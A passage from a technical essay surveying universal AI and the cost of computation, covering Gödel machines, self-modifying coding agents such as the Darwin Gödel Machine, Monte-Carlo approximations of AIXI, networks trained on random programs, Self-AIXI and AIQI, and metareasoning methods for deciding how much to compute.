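Schmidhuber gave OOPS a lot of help, however. He chose the warm-up tasks, supplied special instructions for moving disks, and raised the probabilities of the instructions most likely to be useful. He also calculated that a language with only the seven instructions in the core of the Hanoi program would have given that core a probability of about one in a million. This is about 13,000 times the probability of the program that OOPS found, so a well-chosen language would have helped more than the warm-up did.

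OOPS can't invent easier problems for itself, and solving a badly chosen series of problems can take longer than solving the final one alone. It also has to reset its surroundings after each failed program, which is possible in a simulation but often not with a physical robot. Search time still grows exponentially with the length of the new code. Schmidhuber estimated that a computer with the mass of the sun, working at the physical limit, might find an extra 200 bits of program in a minute, but that 300 bits would remain out of reach for centuries.

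### Rewriting only after a proof

OOPS has a fixed outer procedure that no program it finds can replace. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that can rewrite any part of its own software. The machine starts with an ordinary program for acting in its environment and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, what is known about the environment, and a utility function that accounts for the time and resources spent on computing.

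The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the machine's software and a proof that making the rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the software as it is. The machine makes the rewrite as soon as the searcher finds both. The rewrite can even replace the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proved that every such rewrite is "globally optimal", as long as the axioms are consistent. The proof that justifies a rewrite must show that changing the software now is better than leaving it as it is and letting the search continue, which might find a better rewrite later. A rewrite's utility includes its effect on all later rewrites, so there is also no regress of deciding how to decide.

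The theorem guarantees only that the machine will make no change it should have postponed, so a machine that never finds a proof, and therefore never changes, also satisfies it.

Some of the proofs a Gödel machine needs are easy to find. Suppose the machine starts out running AIXI*tl* in an environment where pressing a lever always brings a reward. AIXI*tl* would earn nothing during its enormous setup phase, and with suitable axioms there is a short proof that the machine should abandon the setup and press the lever. The delay reduces the machine's utility, even though it is not reflected in order-of-magnitude guarantees.

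Most useful changes are harder to prove useful. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some true statements about the machine have no proof from its axioms. A more practical difficulty is search time. The initial proof searcher is a form of Levin search, so a proof technique with probability P takes on the order of 1/P times as long to find as to run. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to an AI system that writes code. The tool may help or confuse the system, depending on how its language model was trained, and nobody can derive from axioms which will happen. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible Gödel machine "remained elusive" until capable language-model agents appeared, and the later systems test their changes instead of proving them useful.

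### Learned guesses and tests

The bound for OOPS, 8t/P, may help explain why language models have made program search practical. If a model writes a working program once in a thousand attempts, P is 1/1,000, whereas Levin search has a P of about one in a trillion for a 40-bit program. Each attempt takes more computation because the model has to run, and training the model took a great deal more, though that is spread over many uses. A P that is a billion times higher can offset much of this extra computation.

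A designer who relies on the model gives up Levin's guarantee that every short program gets a minimum share of the time. Running Levin search on half the machine would easily restore it, but everything else would then take twice as long, and the search would be very unlikely to find a program of more than about 50 bits. Genewein and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system by Novikov and colleagues that evolved faster algorithms for multiplying matrices, a problem for which Hutter's method would need an impossibly long proof search.

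The Darwin Gödel Machine uses learned guesses to modify its own code. It begins with a simple coding agent made of a fixed language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The new version then takes a coding test of 10 tasks and, if it passes, a longer one. Any version that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

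After 80 rounds, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. The language model stayed the same throughout, so the gain came from better tools and procedures, such as replacing a single passage instead of a whole file. The gain also carried over to a newer model. With that model, the original agent solved 19% of the tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5%. One run took about two weeks.

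Zhang and colleagues gave up proof, so nothing guarantees that a change is worth making. A score on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so many small improvements can't be distinguished from luck. Choosing the highest scorer also exaggerates the gain. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, a gain nearly a third smaller. Unlike the Gödel machine's utility function, the score also doesn't account for the two weeks of computing.

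The system also loses global optimality. It keeps its weaker agents because a search that accepted only immediate improvements could get stuck. On SWE-bench, two versions in the best agent's lineage scored lower than their parents.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, also from 2025, addresses this by rating an agent on the results of all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under reasonable assumptions, knowing the true value of this rating is enough to simulate a Gödel machine. But the system has to estimate the rating from the descendants it has tested so far, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

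The Darwin Gödel Machine also relied on the assumption that an agent that gets better at coding tests gets better at improving itself. This is plausible for coding but not for most other tasks. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore let the system edit its own procedure for generating improvements, part of which people had written by hand in the earlier version. The system's test score for predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper rose from 0 to 0.71, though the initial score was 0 only because the agent didn't print its answers in the required format. The earlier system scored 0.59 after people had adapted it to the task, and the difference between 0.59 and 0.71 was not statistically significant.

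The original improvement procedure made almost no progress in 50 rounds on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, while procedures that had developed on other tasks produced much better graders. OOPS got the same kind of benefit from its warm-up. But the language model and the tests were fixed, and in the main experiments the rule for choosing which agent to modify was fixed too. Zhang and colleagues concluded that they had not yet shown self-accelerating improvement.

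## Have computable approximations of AIXI worked?

AIXI's formula sums over all the programs that fit the agent's history, which is incomputable, and works through every sequence of actions and percepts up to the horizon, which takes exponential time. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues (2010) replaced each part with computations a workstation could do in seconds. They presented their agent as the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI.

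### A smaller prior

Veness and colleagues replaced programs with *prediction suffix trees*, which predict the next bit of the history from the last few bits, called the context. For example, one small tree makes one prediction if the last bit was 1 and, if it was 0, one of two others depending on the bit before it. Each prediction depends on how often 0 and 1 have followed that context. If 1 has followed a context three times and 0 has followed it six times, the estimated probability of a 1 coming next is (3 + ½)/(9 + 1) = 0.35.

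The prior favours small trees, as AIXI's favours short programs. A code describes each tree's shape, using one bit for every branching point and every endpoint, except that endpoints at the greatest allowed depth need none. If trees can be three levels deep, the small tree above takes five bits, so its weight is 2<sup>−5</sup>, or 1/32. The mixture is

Υ(e<sub>1</sub>…e<sub>m</sub> | a<sub>1</sub>…a<sub>m</sub>) = Σ 2<sup>−Γ(T)</sup> × P(e<sub>1</sub>…e<sub>m</sub> | T, a<sub>1</sub>…a<sub>m</sub>), over all suffix trees T up to depth D

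where Γ(T) is the length of the tree's code. Υ takes the place of ξ at the end of AIXI's formula, and the rest of the formula stays the same.

There are 26 trees with up to three levels and 458,330 with up to five. The experiments used depths of 32 to 96, which allow far too many trees to list. A method called *context tree weighting* computes the exact sum over all of them without listing them. At each node, it averages the probability from looking no further back with the probability from looking back one more bit. A new bit affects only the nodes along one path, so the work per bit grows in proportion to the depth.

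The only approximation is therefore the use of suffix trees instead of programs, but it greatly reduces the range of patterns the agent can learn. For example, AIXI would soon learn to predict the digits of π, while an agent using suffix trees would do no better than chance.

### Sampling the future

One of the test games has four actions, two possible percepts and a horizon of 12 moves, so there are 8<sup>12</sup>, or about 69 billion, possible futures. Veness and colleagues sampled a few hundred or a few thousand of them before each move, using a version of *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method already common in programs that play Go.

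Each simulation starts from the agent's real history. The search picks an action, draws a percept at random from Υ, adds both to the imagined history and repeats. When it reaches a situation that no earlier simulation has visited, it plays random actions up to the horizon. It then uses the total reward to update a running average for every action along the way. For the rest of the simulation, Υ predicts as if the imagined percepts had really occurred, so an action can also score well because of what the agent would learn from it.

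The search should mostly try the actions that look best, without writing off the others after a few unlucky samples. In a situation it has visited before, it picks the action with the highest value of

average reward + C × √(log T / T<sub>a</sub>)

Here the average is on a scale from 0 to 1, T is the number of simulations that have passed through the situation, and T<sub>a</sub> is the number that tried action a. Suppose 80 simulations went left, averaging 0.6, and 20 went right, averaging 0.5. If C is 1, the scores are 0.84 for left and 0.98 for right, so the next simulation goes right. If C is 0.3, they are 0.67 and 0.64, so it goes left.

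This sampled search replaces the chain of maxima and sums in AIXI's formula. It is an anytime algorithm, and its estimates converge to the exact values as the number of simulations grows. Veness and colleagues set the number of simulations themselves instead of letting the agent decide when to stop.

### Nine small games

The agent starts each game without knowing the rules and receives only strings of bits. In the game Tiger, for example, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. The reward is 10 for opening the door to the gold, −100 for opening the door to the tiger, and −1 for listening, which locates the tiger correctly 85% of the time. After listening once, opening the door that seems safer gives an average reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If listening again gives the same answer, the door is safe with probability 97%, and opening it gives an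 average reward of about 6.7.

Veness and colleagues ran the games on an eight-core workstation. The table shows what the agent needed for optimal or nearly optimal play and its average reward per move. The last column shows the reward with a simpler search that runs the same number of simulations but builds no tree and plays randomly after the first action.

| Game | Moves of experience | Simulations per move | Seconds per move | Reward | Reward without a tree |
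|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
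| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The tree made a clear difference in only two games. In Extended Tiger, the agent starts in a chair and has to listen while seated, then stand up before it can open a door. Random play rarely does this in the right order. In biased rock-paper-scissors, the opponent always repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise chooses at random. The best policy is to play scissors against the random choices and paper after losing to rock. Scissors breaks even against the random choices but loses to rock a third of the time, so the agent gets one sure win every four rounds on average, or 0.25 per round. Veness and colleagues thought that most of their games depended less on planning several steps ahead than on learning an accurate model.

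They also compared the agent with two earlier general-purpose learners. U-Tree uses statistical tests to group histories into states, and Active-LZ predicts with a method from data compression. The new agent did at least as well as both on all eight games. U-Tree was good at most of them, but its tests were so slow that it could make only about 50,000 moves in two days. Active-LZ learned slowly. It also has to go through every possible percept on each move, so it couldn't play tic-tac-toe in a reasonable time.

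The ninth game was a version of Pacman with about 10<sup>60</sup> possible states, in which the agent could sense only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. It sometimes moved erratically in long, empty corridors, possibly because its trees used only the last 96 bits of its history, which cover fewer than four moves.

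AIXI explores whenever it expects the information to bring more reward than it gives up by exploring. The approximation lost this attractive property, because the calculation needs a long horizon and the agent could look only 2 to 12 moves ahead. Veness and colleagues therefore made it move at random some of the time while it was learning. In tic-tac-toe, their settings imply that about 60% of its moves were still random after half a million moves.

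They wrote that the agent would do badly wherever a suffix tree of limited depth predicts badly, and that it would be unrealistic to expect it to cope with real images or sound. They hoped to add richer models and more processors, but little seems to have come of this. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, noted that there were many theorems about AIXI and its relatives but little experimental work, and their own experiments used small grid worlds. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, tested a new universal agent on three of the games in the table.

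### Training a network on random programs

Context tree weighting is fast because suffix trees are simple. Another option is to keep programs as the hypotheses and train a neural network to imitate the mixture over them. Most of the computation then happens once, during training, and each later prediction needs little.

This can work because training adjusts the network to lower its *log loss*, a penalty that grows as the probability it gave to the actual next symbol shrinks. Suppose a generator prints 0000… three quarters of the time and 0101… the rest of the time. After a single 0, the network minimizes its average loss by giving another 0 a probability of 0.75. After 00, it does so by predicting 0 with certainty. A fully trained network would therefore make the same predictions as Bayes' rule, without being given the two patterns. Its weights no longer change after training, but its predictions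 still adapt as it reads the sequence.

If a universal machine running random programs replaces this generator, the ideal network computes Solomonoff's universal prior. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried this with a programming language of seven instructions. Real programs have to stop, so the researchers limited each one to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 symbols of output. Few random programs print anything interesting, so they made promising ones more likely, which increased the yield 137-fold. They proved that the prior stays universal under such changes, roughly as long as every program still has some chance of being chosen.

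They trained five kinds of network in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences. Since nobody can compute Solomonoff's predictions for comparison, they also trained networks on data from random suffix trees, for which context tree weighting gives the best possible predictions. The largest transformer matched those predictions almost exactly. This is good evidence that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can learn to average over a huge class of models without being programmed to. But on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training, the transformers failed, and LSTMs, an older type of network, performed best.

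For the random programs, the networks could be compared only with a loose upper limit on the loss of Solomonoff's predictor. Every network's loss was below that limit, and larger networks did better. The networks did worse on sequences from longer programs, as the theory would suggest. Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested whether the training carried over to 15 tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The transformers' accuracy rose slightly. LSTMs gained the most on suffix-tree data.

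### Is pretraining an approximation of universal prediction?

Developers pretrain language models the same way, by minimising log loss on a very large and varied collection of sequences. Grau-Moya and colleagues write that these models' ability to learn a new task from a few examples could be seen as a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff's predictor. Genewein and colleagues describe pretraining as a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression that improves with scale.

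Part of this argument is proved. With enough samples from the random-program generator, the observed frequencies converge to the universal prior, and the predictor with the lowest log loss is the one that matches them. Concluding that a trained network converges to the prior also requires assuming that the network can represent the prior and that training finds it. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions "unrealistic" and say that, given them, the conclusion follows "tautologically".

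A real network gets only close to the lowest loss. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how much this matters. Let w be the weight of an environment in the mixture, and suppose that the network's average loss over whole sequences is within η bits of the minimum. Its total squared error in that environment is then at most about

1.1 × (log<sub>2</sub>(1/w) + η/w)

The second term is the amount the approximation adds to the bound. If η is 0.001, the bound for an environment with a 10-bit description and a weight of about 2<sup>−10</sup> is 12, only slightly worse than for the ideal predictor. With a 30-bit description, the bound is 1.2 million.

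Such failures are possible because training barely penalises them. Suppose that a certain opening occurs in only one in 2<sup>30</sup> sequences (about a billion), and that coin tosses replace the ideal predictor's next million predictions after it. Each toss adds at most one bit of loss, and only when the opening occurs, so the average loss rises by less than 0.001 bits. But in an environment that always begins with this opening and then follows a fixed pattern, all million predictions are bad, and each adds ½ to the squared error. Li and Teng proved that errors on this scale are possible for infinitely many environments.

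Their average-case result is much more encouraging. If environments come up as often as they did in training, the approximation adds only an amount proportional to η. If some come up C times as often, the bound is of order log C + Cη. A model can therefore score very well on typical tasks and fail badly on rare ones. Extra training data for rare but important tasks should help. An agent probably faces this problem more than a predictor does, because its own actions can take it into unusual situations.

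The remaining step, from random programs to internet text, is an analogy. A language model approximates a mixture over the processes that produced its training text, weighted by what people wrote. A task with a very short program may rarely appear in that text. Grau-Moya and colleagues see this weighting as an advantage because it matches the tasks people care about, and they are surely right. But it also means that guarantees about short programs don't apply to language models, and nobody knows the values of η or C for them.

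"Resource-bounded" is also a weak description here. It means that the approximation uses limited resources and would improve with more. Russell and Subramanian's standard requires the best program for a given machine, and none of these results address whether a transformer trained on log loss is close to being that program.

### An agent that predicts itself

AIXI consists of prediction and planning, so an agent with a perfect predictor would still have to plan. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023) proposed an agent that learns most of its planning too. They were encouraged by AlphaZero and MuZero, game-playing systems that combine search with a policy learned from the results of that search.

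Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture over environments and adds a mixture over policies as a model of its own behaviour. After every action, it gives more weight to the policies that predicted the action well. It estimates the expected reward of taking each possible next action and then behaving as the self-model predicts, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. In AIXI's formula, this keeps the first maximum and replaces the later ones with averages over the agent's own predicted actions. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people plan in much the same way, since they make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

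Self-AIXI can choose badly if it underestimates how well it will act later. Suppose going left earns 4, and going right earns nothing but leads to a choice between 10 and 0. AIXI assumes it will take the 10, so it goes right. If Self-AIXI's self-model gives only a 30% chance of taking the 10, going right has an estimated value of 3, so the agent goes left. If it reached the second choice, it would take the 10 and its self-model would improve, but it never goes right.

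Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, but only under additional assumptions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives a counterexample to the general claim, using a particular computable environment and universal machine. The counterexample also applies to agents that plan any fixed number of steps ahead before relying on the self-model. According to *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), Self-AIXI still has to explore enough to collect the right data.

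Kim and Lee consider the original assumptions unjustified and repaired the proof by making Self-AIXI explore, taking a random action with a small fixed probability. In the example, the agent would sometimes go right, take the 10 and correct its self-model. In the long run, its expected reward comes close to the best possible, and how close depends on how often it explores. This result is purely theoretical, since Kim and Lee ran experiments only on a separate agent of their own.

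### An agent without a world model

That agent, called AIQI, has no model of the environment either. It learns to predict its future reward from its history and the action it is considering. It then takes the action with the highest predicted reward, except for occasional random moves. Most practical reinforcement learning is "model-free" in this sense, but Kim and Lee were the first to prove that a model-free agent is close to optimal in such a general class of environments.

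The main technical problem is that an agent predicting its reward over the next H moves can't check the prediction until those moves are over. Kim and Lee solve this with N separate predictors that take turns, where N is at least H, so that the result of each one's last prediction is available by its next turn.

They proved that, for any tolerance ε, suitable settings eventually bring the agent's expected reward within ε of the best possible. Suppose ε is 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each reward counts for 10% less than the one before. An agent then satisfies the theorem's conditions if it explores once in 1,000 moves, looks 66 moves ahead, distinguishes 1,000 levels of total reward and uses 104 predictors. These numbers are modest, but the theorem gives no upper bound on how long the learning takes.

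The theorem also requires a *grain of truth*, meaning that the class of possible predictors must include the correct one for the agent's own behaviour. That behaviour depends on the predictors the agent uses. One known solution is a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. Ordinary computers don't have such oracles, but *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* uses them to restate the results about Self-AIXI.

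Because AIQI has no world model, it can learn to prefer the wrong move when it learns by watching someone else. Suppose a sequence of correct moves always earns 1, a wrong first move earns 0.3, and a correct first move with a later mistake earns 0. AIQI watches a player who, after a correct first move, finishes the sequence only 15% of the time. For that player, the correct first move is worth 0.15 on average and a wrong one 0.3, so AIQI learns to prefer the wrong one. AIXI could work out the rule from the same observations and play correctly. Kim and Lee proved that AIQI can fail in this way even when an optimal policy is available.

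They also built a computable version of AIQI based on context tree weighting. They compared it with the agent of Veness and colleagues on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, repeating each experiment eight times. Given the same computing time, AIQI earned more reward in all three games, because it doesn't have to simulate anything before it moves.

This comparison puts the older agent at a disadvantage. In rock-paper-scissors it got 200 simulations per move, against the 5,000 it had needed for nearly optimal play in 2010. In poker it played 10,000 moves instead of 5 million. Kim and Lee acknowledge that it can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. Their result is still relevant to designers, who have to compare agents on the same machine in the same time. However, the version of the newer agent they tested leaves out a buffer that the proof requires,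 and its suffix trees can't represent every environment, so the theorem doesn't explain why it did well.

### Has the theory influenced modern AI?

Genewein and colleagues wrote in 2026 that practical algorithms that scale remain "elusive". They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which isn't enough by itself to build a modern combustion engine. They also write that modern AI developments are arguably "not mainly driven by Universal AI theory". That is a substantial concession from a group that includes Hutter and Shane Legg, who did much to develop the theory, and several of the researchers who trained networks on random programs.

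Genewein and colleagues still think the theory may help explain why current methods work. Self-AIXI and AIQI suggest that a universal agent can rely mostly on prediction, and Grau-Moya and colleagues' results suggest that training on log loss can, in principle, produce a universal predictor. Together, these would give a reason to pretrain a very large model on very broad data and then add explicit planning, which is roughly what AI developers do. Genewein and colleagues call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". They leave open how closely the planning tools around today's models match the theory, and note that the models still have trouble with continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning.

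The explanation is plausible, but it came after the success it explains, and many other accounts also give reason to expect that more data and larger models help. A prediction more specific to this theory is that training on output from random programs should improve ordinary models. Grau-Moya and colleagues proposed mixing such data into existing training sets, and Li and Teng give theoretical grounds for expecting a benefit on some tasks. So far, the small transfer gains from 2024 are the closest thing to a test. A large gain in a full-sized language model would be much stronger evidence for the theory than the success of ordinary pretraining, which developers achieved without using it.

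## How should an agent decide what is worth thinking about?

Veness and colleagues built an agent that ran the same number of simulations before every game move, whether the choice was easy or hard. An agent might do better to settle easy choices quickly and save its computing time for close ones. *Metareasoning* is deciding which computations to perform and when to stop and act.

Most work on metareasoning relies on the *value of computation*, which is the expected improvement in the final decision from one more computation, minus the value of the time and other resources it uses. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) used it to control search in games, treating each search step as a decision with a value in the same units as the result of the game.

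Suppose one action is worth 0.5 for certain, and a second is equally likely to be worth any value between 0 and 1. The second is also worth 0.5 on average, so an agent that chooses immediately can expect 0.5 either way. Suppose also that a computation would reveal the second action's exact value. Half the time, that value is above 0.5, with an average of 0.75, so the agent chooses the second action and gains 0.25 on average. The rest of the time, it chooses the first action and gains nothing. The computation therefore adds 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 to the value the agent can expect, and the agent should perform it only if the time and other resources it uses are worth less than that.

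In general, if α is the value of the action that currently looks best and p(x) is the probability density of another action's value after the computation, the expected benefit is

∫<sub>α</sub><sup>∞</sup> (x − α) p(x) dx

If the certain action is worth 0.7 instead of 0.5, the benefit falls to 0.045. If it is worth 1 or more, the benefit is zero, even though the second action's value is still uncertain, because no result could change the choice.

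This benefit differs from the amount of information a computation provides. If one action is worth 0.500 and the other is equally likely to be worth 0.499 or 0.501, finding out which is better provides a full bit of information but improves the decision by only 0.0005 on average. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) shows that an agent that always picks the most informative computation may get an arbitrarily small fraction of the available benefit. The two measures agree when the final output is a probability forecast scored by log loss, but an agent choosing an action is rarely in that situation.

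### One step at a time

The benefit of a computation is hard to calculate because it depends on what the agent will compute afterwards. Russell and Wefald simplified the problem by valuing each computation as if it were the last. Under this one-step, or *myopic*, rule, the agent performs the computation with the highest value, updates its estimates and repeats. It stops when no single computation is worth the time it takes.

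The rule can fail when two computations are useful only together. Suppose a chess player can choose between a safe move that always draws, worth 0.5, and a sacrifice that wins unless the opponent has a good reply. The player has two possible replies to check, each with an even chance of being good, independently of the other. One good reply is enough to make the player lose, so the sacrifice wins a quarter of the time.

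If the player checks one answer and it is good, the safe move is best. If it is bad, the sacrifice wins half the time, which is no better than a certain draw. The first check has a one-step value of zero because neither result improves the decision, so a player who considers only one check at a time takes the draw immediately. But a player who is prepared to check both answers will find a certain win a quarter of the time. That win is worth 0.5 more than a draw, so the average gain is 0.125. The player can stop if the first answer is good, so this plan takes 1.5 checks on average. The player should therefore start checking if each check lowers the payoff by less than about 0.083.

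Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) say in *Learning to select computations* that the one-step rule is optimal if each computation improves the decision less than the one before. Dean and Boddy's scheduler needed diminishing returns for the same reason. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) proved in *Selecting Computations* that the optimal policy keeps computing whenever the one-step rule does, so the rule never computes for too long, though it may stop too soon.

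### Othello

Russell and Wefald themselves showed that the one-step assumption was "untenable in general", but it worked well in Othello. Their program, MGSS*, soundly beat an alpha-beta program that estimated the strength of positions in the same way. Alpha-beta, the standard refinement of minimax, skips positions that cannot affect the choice of move and searches the rest to a fixed depth. MGSS* also skips positions that could affect the choice but probably won't improve it enough to be worth the effort.

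*Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), which dates from about 1990, describes a version that decides separately for each successor of a position whether to examine it. Against alpha-beta search to a depth of two moves, it drew 8–8 and examined 9,280 positions to its opponent's 44,866. Against alpha-beta search to a depth of six, it won 6–2 and examined 76,371 positions, about a sixtieth of its opponent's 4,640,323.

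Eight games are too few to show much about playing strength, since a player would win at least six of them against an equal opponent about 14% of the time. The saving in positions examined is much too large to be luck. But it is measured in positions rather than seconds, so it leaves out the time the program spends calculating which position to examine next.

The method did not become standard. The Chessprogramming Wiki describes Othello programs as dominated by alpha-beta and its variants, and mentions MGSS* only as an alternative proposal. The value of computation may have been more useful for explaining existing search methods. For example, A*, a standard method for finding the shortest route, always extends the partial route with the lowest sum of the distance so far and the estimated distance remaining. A faster variant, which can miss the shortest route, multiplies the estimate by a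 weight greater than one. Tuisov derived both orderings by maximising an approximate value of computation, given a simple model of the errors in the estimates. A designer can use the derivation to see which assumptions about those errors correspond to a given weight, though it doesn't reproduce A*'s guarantee of finding the shortest route.

### Beliefs as positions, computations as moves

An agent can do better than the one-step rule by treating deliberation as a sequence of decisions. Hay and colleagues formalised this as a *metalevel decision process*. Each state is what the agent believes given the results of its computations so far. In each state, the agent can perform another computation or stop. A computation reduces the agent's reward by c and leads to a new belief, with probabilities determined by the current one. When the agent stops, it receives the expected value of the action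 that then looks best.

We can solve the process for the chess player by working backwards, with a cost of 0.05 per check. If the first check gives a bad answer, the second leads to either a certain win or the draw, for an average of 0.75. Subtracting the cost leaves 0.70, which is better than stopping with 0.5. At the start, the first check leads to 0.70 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average is 0.60, or 0.55 after the cost, which is still better than 0.5, so the player should check.

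Real deliberation is usually noisier than this, because a simulation gives evidence about an action's value rather than the exact value. Hay and colleagues proved that the expected number of computations under the optimal policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. If the agent in the first example can learn about the uncertain action only through simulations that succeed or fail, with c = 0.001, then perfect information is worth 0.125 and the optimal policy runs at most 125 simulations on average. Hay and colleagues also proved that, for this problem, the optimal policy never runs more than 0.25/c − 3 = 247 simulations.

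Some problems have no such maximum. In one of Hay and colleagues' examples, the uncertain action succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, and the alternative succeeds half the time. Only the difference between the numbers of successes and failures matters. If each simulation reduces the agent's utility by a small enough amount, the agent should continue while this difference is −1, 0 or 1. Starting from 0, the next two results cancel out with probability 4/9 (the paper gives 1/3, which seems to be a slip), returning the agent to 0. It will eventually stop with probability one, but a long run of cancelling results can reduce its utility by more than the decision was worth. Continuing is still optimal, because the agent can't recover the utility it has already lost, and at 0 the next simulation is as valuable as the first.

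They also found that the best computation to do next can depend on an action whose value is already known. Suppose the first action is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, the second is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and finding out either value subtracts 0.2 from the agent's total. If a third action is known to be worth 0, investigating the first action first gives an expected total of 1.05, compared with 1.01 for starting with the second. If the third action is known to be worth 1, starting with the second is better, with an expected total of 1.20 compared with 1.14. A designer therefore can't score each action using only the results for that action and have the agent always investigate the one with the highest score.

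### Simulations are not slot machines

Scores of that kind do work for some bandit problems, in which a gambler chooses among several slot machines. The usual selection rule in Monte Carlo tree search, which Veness and colleagues used, comes from research on these problems. The tree-search version of the rule is called UCT, and MoGo, a successful Go program, was built around it.

Hay and colleagues argue that this "applies bandit algorithms to problems that are not bandit problems". A gambler loses money on every pull of a bad machine, so a good bandit rule rarely tries machines that look bad. But a simulated blunder does no more harm than a simulated good move, because only the move the program finally plays counts. The bandit rule therefore runs too few simulations of actions that look poor now but might turn out to be the best. It also doesn't specify when to stop, since bandit theory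 assumes the gambler keeps playing.

The one-step rule isn't a good replacement here. If one move has won 60 of 100 simulations and another 50 of 100, one more simulation can't reverse their order, so its one-step value is zero. *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* (2012) reports that this happens often in tree search.

Hay and colleagues proposed a compromise, the *blinkered* policy, under which an agent considers any number of further simulations as long as they are all of the same action. This policy is never worse than the one-step rule, and the agent can compute it by solving a small, separate problem for each action.

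The first test of the blinkered policy was a choice among 25 actions with unknown success rates. Regret was the value lost by not choosing the best action, plus a penalty for each simulation. Over a wide range of penalties, the blinkered policy had significantly lower regret than all the others. The one-step rule stopped improving as the penalty shrank, because it soon reached a point where no single result could change its choice. The bandit rule did worse than the blinkered policy even with a good stopping rule added. In a second test, every method ran a fixed number of simulations, between 200 and 2,000, so the stopping rule didn't matter. The bandit rule again did considerably worse than rules based on estimates of the value of information.

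Hay and colleagues tested their method in Go by modifying Pachi, a strong open-source program, and playing on a 9 × 9 board. The modified version used the estimated value of information to choose which of its own next moves to simulate. It kept UCT for the rest of the tree, where they had no better method. It stopped when the estimated value of another simulation fell below a small threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against Pachi's ordinary UCT engine.

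Each setting had 1,000 games, so the advantage over UCT is real, but it may have come as much from better stopping as from a better choice of simulations. The advantage was largest for medium budgets, because stopping early led to poor moves when there were few simulations, and the simulations it saved were hardly needed when there were many. The UCT engine was also not Pachi's strongest, since Hay and colleagues wanted to avoid features that would obscure the comparison.

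### Who decides how long to decide?

Calculating the value of a computation is also a computation. In the first example, suppose the exact evaluation reduces the agent's utility by 0.10. It is still worth performing, for a net gain of 0.025. But if working this out reduces utility by another 0.03, the agent ends up with 0.495 on average, less than the 0.5 it would have had by choosing at once. Deciding whether to make that calculation would use resources too, so the regress of deciding how to decide is a practical objection to metareasoning.

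In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015) encountered the regress when studying robots that plan while the world changes around them. A drone, for instance, uses power to hover while it thinks. In their model, the robot can either run its planner for one more step or take the action the planner currently recommends. They proved that finding the best way to alternate between the two takes at most polynomially longer than running the planner until it finishes.

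They nevertheless concluded that optimal metareasoning was "utterly impractical". Their method has to record every state the planner goes through, which may mean running the planner to the end, and by then the robot has its plan and no longer needs to know how long to think. The extra computation is also too large to ignore, so the robot has to divide its time between planning and metareasoning, which is a new metareasoning problem.

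Other versions of the problem are hard even without a regress. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* considers an agent that must divide its deliberation among several possible actions. This problem is NP-hard even when evaluating each action is extremely simple, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. If the agent must instead choose a limited number of computations to find out what state the world is in, the general problem is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder still.

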